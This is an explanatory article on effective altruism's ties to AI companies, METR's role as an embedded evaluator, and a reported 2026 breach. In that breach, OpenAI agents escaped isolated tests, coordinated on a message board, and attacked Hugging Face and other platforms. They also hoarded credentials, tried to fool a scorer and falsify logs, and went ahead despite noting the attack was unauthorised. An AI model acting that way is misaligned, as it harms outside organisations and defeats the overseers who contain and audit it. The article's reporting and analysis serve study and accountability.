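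Some people who had helped write state AI laws did win seats in Congress. Scott Wiener won a House seat, and Public First had given $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, also won with the network's help. That law is mainly about discrimination by automated systems, so Public First was willing to back someone whose record was outside the movement's usual concerns.

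Candidates also did not always share their donors' views. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after his victory. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than AI money.

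Passing a law is still much harder than blocking one. An AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and two-thirds of both houses to override a veto from Trump, who opposes binding rules. Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. If he is right, they would need four Republican senators to pass a bill, and 11 senators and up to 40 House members to override a veto. Wiblin thinks they could probably win over four senators, but couldn't override a veto unless a new AI disaster shocks Congress. In the meantime, he expects progress from measures that Republicans already like, such as export controls, and from the annual defence bill, which a president can't easily veto.

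## Ties to AI companies and to the evaluators who check them

Until Congress passes a binding law, the people best placed to restrain a frontier developer are mostly those whose oversight the company has accepted, such as the directors of a nonprofit parent or outside testers. People with EA ties have held several of these positions. Others with EA ties have founded, funded or worked for the companies, and some overseers have known people at the companies for a decade.

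### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Karnofsky's foundation recommended giving $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory little more than a year old, and Karnofsky got a seat on its board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that the foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few groups trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world profoundly. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and press for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. In a prediction that has held up well, the foundation also said that if such AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks.

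The foundation disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI. Another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, lived there too, and he and Dario were both technical advisers to the foundation. Christiano later founded the research group from which the evaluator METR emerged. Many of the ties that critics now describe as conflicts of interest began among the people who lived in that house.

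The grant had critics inside the movement's own circles. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that it was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the real benefit to OpenAI was an endorsement as a safety project. Commenters on a later forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, disagreed. One recalled that Sam Altman had invited the foundation to join in and would not have minded a refusal. Another rejected the idea that OpenAI owed its existence to the grant. That commenter was right, because wealthy technologists had launched OpenAI in 2015.

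It is harder to say what the board seat achieved. The foundation had promised to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". The best answer on the forum was that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that a single director's influence is very hard to prove.

### Altman's removal and return

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife and brother-in-law launched Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, of Georgetown's CSET and formerly of Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. By then OpenAI had a for-profit arm, but the nonprofit's directors still controlled it and had a duty to put humanity ahead of investors. They could dismiss the chief executive if they thought he was endangering that mission.

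On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave no examples. Four of the six directors made the decision, including Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had served on the board of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other two, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, had no comparable ties to EA. Altman and Greg Brockman held the remaining seats, so the majority needed all four votes, and the two directors with EA ties could not have dismissed him on their own.

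The decision lasted less than a week. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part. Many of them also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

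The directors explained so little that others offered their own explanations. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. The story spread that people afraid of AI had tried to wreck the leading AI company, and opponents of the movement have cited it ever since as proof that effective altruists can't be trusted with power.

Later accounts don't fit that story well. Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for two days, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the board removed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't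 check how the firm weighed the evidence.

That May, Toner said Altman had misinformed the board about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told it that he owned the company's startup fund. She also said the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that much of its material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the case against Altman came largely from two senior executives with no known role in EA, it is hard to call his removal an EA plot.

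Safety and honesty were partly connected, though. A board that exists to keep AI development safe depends on what the chief executive tells it, so directors who worried about AI had more reason than most to mind being misled. Suspicion also persisted because of a report in The Information that the directors had approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he declined. A director looking for a safety-minded successor might well have thought of him first, but to an OpenAI investor the approach looked like an attempt to hand the company to a rival.

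Whatever the directors' motive, the episode went badly as a test of nonprofit control. They had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but they could not keep the staff or the computing power without him. They might have done better by publishing their evidence on the first day.

### Anthropic's investors, relatives and trustees

EA donors gave OpenAI a grant and bought shares in Anthropic. In 2021, Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried led a second round of $580 million and supplied about $500 million of it. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold the stake for about $1.3 billion, ending that tie.

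Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic still matters. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes estimates that he and Cari Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes later put the stake at no more than 0.8 percent of the company, worth up to $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring "no personal benefit". That answers the charge that he is lobbying to enrich himself. But if Anthropic's shares rise, the main funders of AI safety work have more to give away, and a grantee might prefer not to damage the company that makes its donor richer.

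Anthropic also tried to create a better check on itself than OpenAI's board. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group with no financial stake in the company that elects some of its directors and, over time, a majority. The first five trustees all had some connection to EA institutions. Zachary Robinson was running an EA charity and now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism. Neil Buddy Shah had been a senior manager at GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl ran a charity that GiveWell had supported. The other two, Christiano and Jason Matheny of RAND, have since left the trust. Later trustees have included Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank.

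Unlike OpenAI's old board, the trust's members choose directors but don't manage the company. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, a weakness OpenAI's board didn't have under its formal rules. In a fight like the one at OpenAI, the trustees would also face employees and investors with far more money at stake than OpenAI's had in 2023.

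Anthropic's leaders play down the connection with EA. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) collects their statements. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that "I don't identify with that terminology". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles that guide Claude's behaviour, said EA was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has repeatedly said he is not a member.

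These statements are about identity, so a cap table or a lease can't refute them. But the ties of money, work and family are documented. In a memo that Curi and Caputo obtained, a Trump political adviser calls these ties "The Anthropic knot" and says Amodei helped build the EA network. The relationships the memo cites are mostly real, but they don't show that Amodei takes instructions from the movement or agrees with it on any particular issue.

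### Whether people who feared AI sped it up

Founding companies to build advanced AI seems an odd response to the fear that it might kill everyone. Critics argue that each new laboratory adds competition, which pushes the others to release models sooner and leaves less time to make them safe. Early support from people known for worrying about AI may also have made it easier for talented researchers who shared those worries to join these companies.

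Some of the safety research made AI more useful. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems from people's judgments of which behaviour is better. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race. Amodei also helped lead OpenAI's work on GPT-3, the model family that ChatGPT came from.

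The reply is that somebody was going to build the technology, so it is better for cautious people to be among the leaders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks this works, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company for that reason, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

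In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one to improve safety practices and one to build more powerful systems. He thinks even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate, so rivals gain little by copying them, while the race to build more powerful systems speeds up. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could give up some speed and keep part of the benefit.

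There is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Altman said that OpenAI would do so too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, and two months later OpenAI announced its first assessors. But OpenAI had its own reasons to want outside scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face that summer.

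An earlier example supports both sides. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it at the time. It gave up a chance to be first, as its founders' theory required. The race between AI companies began anyway that November, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

A company's example is also worth less if it drops the practice when it becomes burdensome. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level precautions. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's policy by then had broad thresholds for the fourth level but lacked the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.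 The revision was public, but a promise restrains a company very little if the company can rewrite it before it falls due.

Settling the argument would require knowing how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because of these companies, and how much safer those systems will be. Suppose, with invented figures, that each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A company that brings the danger forward by six months then raises the chance by half a point, and its good example has to lower it by more than that to leave the world safer. If rivals would have got there only a month later without the company, a reduction of a tenth of a point would be enough. People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about Anthropic because they disagree about what OpenAI and Google would have done without it.

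Some of the evidence is in company files. Internal messages could show whether a rival moved up a release because of Claude, and dated drafts could show whether it was planning a safety policy before Anthropic published one. Hiring records could show whether Anthropic's researchers would otherwise have worked on safety, built the same models elsewhere or stayed out of the industry. The acceleration is easier to see in public evidence than the gain in safety, perhaps partly because benchmarks can measure faster progress but there is no record of accidents that were prevented.

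The Economist's editorial in the Hindustan Times also raises the worry that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI. A founder who believes this can justify competing to build it whatever the evidence shows. Outsiders therefore have good reason to want that evidence judged by someone who is neither a founder nor a rival.

### METR's origins, money and findings

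METR is the evaluator usually proposed to check AI companies. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's group. Christiano and Beth Barnes are both former OpenAI researchers. Barnes led the project and turned it into a separate organisation at the end of 2023.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they give it access to models and free tokens for using them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press report, notes that METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The tokens are worth money, and a company that disliked METR's conclusions could stop supplying them.

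The donations have drawn more attention. Protos reports that METR announced $71 million in new commitments over about six months of 2026. The writer Kevin Bass claimed, in a post that drew nearly five million views that September, that the money ultimately depended on Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos did not verify this. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares had not gone to his organisation. Good Ventures can also make grants from its other assets, which it reported as $10.1 billion in its latest tax filing, so Moskovitz's stake doesn't show that METR's funding depends on Anthropic's success. METR could settle most of the question by publishing each donor's share of its income.

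For years METR also had so little access to the laboratories that it had little to protect. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it explained that it had only tried informal evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and had no formal arrangements with them. It wanted people to stop assuming that it was already overseeing the laboratories.

METR has since criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI's effect on AI research, and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

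The more important test came in November, after METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing its staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, again with a lot of uncertainty.

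The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them casually and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

It also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who used to work at Open Philanthropy, as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

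These findings count against the charge that METR protects Anthropic, but some count more than others. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may have welcomed the finding that it was moving twice as fast. That headline result also suited METR's own outlook, because people who worry about AI expect its progress to accelerate. The criticism of the August report is better evidence of independence, because a company about to go public would not want to hear that it has understated a risk.

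Readers can't check most of this for themselves. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than it would like. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons may be true, but a company could also cite commercial sensitivity to withhold almost anything embarrassing.

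### Amodei's proposal and the New York Post's charge

METR's work became a political issue on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he wanted each frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He named METR as an example and immediately committed Anthropic to the plan. He also asked governments to make other companies do the same.

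Such evaluators could verify companies' promises to slow down. A company that says it is holding back a model can easily keep training it in private, and outsiders who test only released models would not know. Evaluators working in the company's offices could check "at the level of nuts and bolts", as Amodei put it in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

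Four days later the New York Post put METR on its front page and called its staff Amodei's handpicked "super-woke globalists". The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) repeats the Post article's main points. METR came out of the group led by Christiano, Amodei's former housemate and colleague. Barnes had close ties to EA as a student, and METR's chief scientist and several of its staff came from Oxford. Townhall, another conservative outlet, adds that EA-aligned donors had supported METR's wider circle and invested in Anthropic, and that Christiano had been a trustee of Anthropic's trust. It reports that METR denied that these ties compromised it.

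Some parts of the charge are stronger than others. A degree or a job at Oxford is no evidence of a conflict of interest, and a student's enthusiasms are weak evidence. Christiano's history with Amodei matters more, but Christiano doesn't run METR. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports a closer tie, this one to OpenAI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended, which reduces the concern but leaves open when he and OpenAI began to discuss the post.

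METR itself disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and praises its candour, but argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluate their models. That is a fair explanation of why the ties exist, but it doesn't make them harmless, and it will become a weaker excuse as the field grows.

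Critics who dislike effective altruism suspect METR's staff of exaggerating the dangers of AI, while those who distrust Anthropic suspect them of going easy on the company. METR could do both by reporting that AI is terrifying and that Anthropic is handling it well. But its review in May and its criticism of the August report are hard to reconcile with the suspicion that it goes easy on Anthropic.

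### How the arrangement compares with an audit

In October, Anthropic published terms that would give six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk staff have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require cuts in narrow, predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was cut.

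These terms are less restrictive than they might have been. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. Other evaluators still have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The company admits the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Financial auditors are the other obvious comparison.

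| | METR inside Anthropic | Auditor of a listed US company | Examiner inside a large US bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Donors, while AI companies supply free model use | The company | The regulator, partly from fees on banks |
| Who appoints? | Anthropic | Independent directors on the audit committee | The regulator |
| Who may publish? | METR, subject to limited cuts | The auditor publishes an opinion but not its working papers | Almost nobody, because findings are confidential |
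| Who can refuse access? | Anthropic | The company, but it would then lack an audit that the law requires | Nobody at the bank, lawfully |

METR's funding compares well with that of financial auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit. Paying auditors this way has caused serious trouble. Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron in 2000 than from auditing it, and approved accounts that turned out to be false. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, though METR's donors may have views about AI, and one of effective altruism's main donors may have a stake in Anthropic.

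METR can also tell the public more than a bank examiner can. The redactions have a parallel in auditing, where investors never see the auditor's working papers. But in the United States, a public board inspects audit firms and can read those papers. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR has the authority to read the unredacted evidence and check METR's judgment.

METR is weakest on appointment and access, because Anthropic chose it, decided what it could see and can end the arrangement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei's answer is that governments should make embedded evaluators compulsory. A company could then no longer throw its evaluators out, but it could still choose friendly ones unless somebody else appointed them,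 as Governor Newsom's panel has suggested for California's auditors.

Auditors also have to follow rules about personal ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which METR reports against. The standard's employment question covers only evaluators who work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so METR could answer no even though one person on its November assessment was talking to Anthropic about a job. American auditors in that position have to leave the engagement. The journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous four years, and under that rule METR would also have had to list a former OpenAI employee who worked on its report about OpenAI and other developers.

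METR disclosed the job talks, which is how Bak-Coleman found them. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but they can't tell by how much. Taking the person off the assessment would have avoided that problem, but it would have made the work somewhat harder for a small organisation with few people who can do it.

The problem extends beyond effective altruists. In November OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, a competitor partly owns one of OpenAI's assessors. The forum's standard would require Goodfire to disclose that stake but wouldn't forbid it.

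Six evaluators may also be too few, however independent they are. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that large banks get rotating teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He expects the six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to miss whatever they have no time to read. Clubic reports that METR keeps the team's work separate from its other projects with Anthropic. This protects the company's secrets but makes it hard for the six to ask their colleagues for help.

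## The case that the movement's influence has been useful

Defenders of effective altruism say that it warned about advanced AI early, paid for safety work that others neglected, and gave governments technical skill they lacked. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of company tests and attacked other firms' computers, much as some of the movement's writers had said they might. These attacks strengthened the claim of early warning, but they also made it easier to overstate.

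### Predictions with dates

Nobody can disprove a warning that AI may be dangerous one day, so predictions that name a date or a mechanism are a better test. The movement's writers have a mixed record on such predictions.

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that one small project might find the right insights and quickly outstrip the rest of the world. But frontier models have come from large companies that spend billions on computation and have rivals close behind. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the opposite mistake and expected progress to be too slow. In 2020 she put even odds on transformative AI by about 2050, and two years later she changed the date to about 2040.

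Cotra gave a better account of how training could go wrong. In 2022 she argued that a company that trains a model by rewarding good results also rewards the model whenever it fools the grader. Such a model may learn to aim for the grade rather than for what the company wanted.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, applied similar reasoning to agents. Scott Alexander, one of its authors, explains the argument in *The Hugging Face Incident* on Astral Codex Ten. Early language models mostly imitated people because they learned to predict text, so many critics concluded that an AI pursuing a single goal at everyone's expense was no longer a concern. Alexander and his co-authors expected this to be only temporarily true, because companies would go on to train models to finish long tasks, which would reward whatever led to success. *AI 2027* also forecast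 that agents would score 85 percent on a standard test of software repair by mid-2025, but the best scored about 75 percent.

Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes a much bolder forecast that Cotra, now at METR, made in August 2026. She wrote that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a "rogue deployment" going inside an AI company, meaning copies that run on the company's computers without its knowledge.

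| Date | Source | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | A small project could suddenly overtake everyone | Wrong so far |
| 2020 | Cotra | Even odds of transformative AI by about 2050 | Undecided, but she soon thought it too late |
| 2022 | Cotra | Models trained on graded results may learn to deceive the grader | OpenAI's agents tried to in July 2026 |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | 85 percent on a coding test by mid-2025 | Missed by about ten points |
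| August 2026 | Cotra | Agents able to sustain a rogue deployment within six months | Not due until February 2027 |

These five examples can't give a success rate. Nobody has collected all of the movement's predictions, and people tend to remember the ones that came true.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI began training several new research models in spring 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant to keep many of the agents in these experiments apart and off the internet. In May, agents found that they could leave each other notes in an internal service that supplied software, and then that they could use it to reach the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this within weeks, but the leaders who handled the service's outage in July did not grasp what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face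 breach* (2026) lists this among several signals the company missed or failed to act on.

In early July OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that were stuck set up a new message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

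The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Early reports said they were after the answers, but they already had those, having worked out within hours how to produce any flag. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it and to falsify the record of their actions. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the effort gained them nothing.

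Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found out four days later that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how far the wording encouraged them to win by any means.

More incidents came to light over the following weeks. The Decoder reported that agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms, and Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model in one of its cyber studies tried to cheat at least sometimes, so the problem isn't limited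 to OpenAI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments.

### What the writers foresaw and what surprised them

Several features of the breach closely fit the movement's old arguments. The agents tried to get a good grade, as Cotra had said they might. Some wrote that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but went ahead anyway. They also collected passwords and access that no single task required. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had long argued that an AI would do this, because such resources are useful for almost any goal.

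By then, researchers had already seen AI systems cheat. OpenAI cites a game-playing agent from about a decade ago that circled a boat-racing course, collecting the same rewards repeatedly, and never finished the race. The movement's writers deserve credit for taking such oddities seriously and for arguing that more capable systems would do worse things.

Platformer reports that the investigation changed Cotra's understanding, because she had not expected so many agents or message boards, or agents that gave up their own runs to help the rest. The simplest version of the theory was wrong on this last point, since an agent that cared only about its own score would not volunteer to fail. OpenAI says the habit of communicating spread from training in which it had taught agents to work in teams.

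The agents were also oddly careless about hiding their cheating. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues observe that they made little effort to falsify their written reasoning, where they discussed the cheating openly. *AI 2027* had described copies of a model secretly working to shape their successors, whereas OpenAI's agents got in each other's way and argued over shared equipment.

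### Why the breach does not show that AI will kill everyone

The agents were trying to get a passing score. In the transcripts the investigators read, every discussion of falsifying records was about deceiving the scoring program, not people. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

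Even Paul Christiano, who thinks an AI takeover could come within three years, says the breach lacked important steps of a takeover attempt. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he argues that it followed almost the same course, but that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. He puts the risk at something like a coin flip if companies build AI as fast and as carelessly as they can, and says any such number is a subjective opinion.

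An example with invented figures shows how much the breach should change someone's mind. The updated probability of each possibility is its starting probability multiplied by the chance that it would lead to such a breach, divided by the sum of these products for all the possibilities, which is 35 percent here.

| Possibility | Before | Chance of such a breach | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents mostly keep to their limits | 50% | 10% | 14% |
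| Agents break limits for a score but would not seek control | 40% | 60% | 69% |
| Agents would go on to seek control | 10% | 60% | 17% |

The breach is a reason for more concern because it raises the probability of the most worrying possibility from 10 percent to 17. That possibility is still a quarter as likely as the milder one, as it was before, because the breach is equally likely under both. An AI that sought control might also fail to gain it, and people might survive even if it succeeded.

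However, the outside investigators did not examine the period between 13 and 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Platformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says the public evidence can't rule out that agents set up hidden copies of themselves, although he doubts that they did.

### Money for neglected work

No published total of AI safety spending covers donors, governments and companies on the same terms, but a few dated sums allow a rough comparison.

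| Date | Who paid | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| By October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | More than $330 million | Preventing harm from future AI models |
| 2023 | British government | £100 million at first | The taskforce that became the AI Security Institute |
| October 2023 | Four AI companies and several donors, including Jaan Tallinn | More than $10 million | A joint fund for safety research |
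| 2024 | US Congress | Up to $10 million | A federal AI safety institute |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | About $400 million | All its AI safety grants |

The claim holds up well for the years before 2023, when governments had barely started and one foundation was paying for much of the work outside the companies. It is weaker now that Britain spends tens of millions of pounds a year on its institute and the OpenAI Foundation has begun to give on a large scale.

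AI companies' own spending on safety research is the largest unknown. They pay many researchers and supply them with computing power, and they may well spend more than donors give. But a company can withdraw its support. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and less than a year later it disbanded the team responsible. Companies also have little reason to fund work that might embarrass them.

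The investigation of the breach is a good example of such work. EA donors had supported both METR and Redwood Research for years, so two organisations with suitable staff were available when OpenAI wanted outside investigators. The investigators corrected a basic mistake about the agents' goal. Their independence had limits. OpenAI set the scope, could remove non-public information, and gave them free use of its models, which Wijk and colleagues estimated was worth about $400,000. There was so much text that they had to rely on AI for much of the analysis, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

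The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile article in a conservative student paper, argues that people with EA ties used the breach to win support for a slowdown. Some certainly did, but the main facts don't depend on them. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own forensic analysis, and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to deny responsibility if it could.

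### Technical skill in government

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that safety researchers have been useful to a government. In 2024 it released Inspect, free software for testing AI models. Inspect gives a model a task and tools, records what the model does and scores the result, so another government or a university can run the same test without building everything from scratch.

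The institute has also given ministers findings that they could not easily have got from companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that the institute's testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, but that the safeguards were improving. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find a general method of extracting dangerous biological information rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. To judge the risk, ministers also need to know that models' success at apprentice-level hacking tasks had meanwhile risen from under 9 percent in 2023 to about 50 percent.

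Effective altruism deserves part of the credit for Britain's AI Security Institute. Jade Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer, had helped found the EA-funded GovAI, and Paul Christiano advised the taskforce that became the institute. But the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and taxpayers paid for the staff and computers. Britain could have recruited from universities and companies alone, though probably more slowly, because few people in 2023 had any practice in testing models for dangerous abilities.

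In the United States, Christiano was head of safety from 2024 to 2026 at what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* calls the centre the most AI-literate part of government. Transformer is a sympathetic source, since its publisher has taken money from Open Philanthropy. It also could not tell whether the White House was consulting the centre on new technical standards, and the centre's expertise does little if the government doesn't ask for it.

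### Credit from outside the movement

The Economist gave the movement its most prominent praise in an October 2026 leader, which the Hindustan Times republished. The leader called it impressive that effective altruists had repeatedly predicted AI's rapid progress, and said that many recent incidents resembled scenarios they had blogged about years earlier. Cotra's forecast of 2050 shows that some of them expected slower progress. The leader's reservations were equally strong. Effective altruists fear that a machine will pursue a single, fatally wrong objective, and The Economist fears that a small group with power over AI could do the same.

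Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, recalls interviewing Cotra and Helen Toner in 2023 and says several scenarios they described "have become nonfiction". His fiancé works at Anthropic, so he is not entirely impartial.

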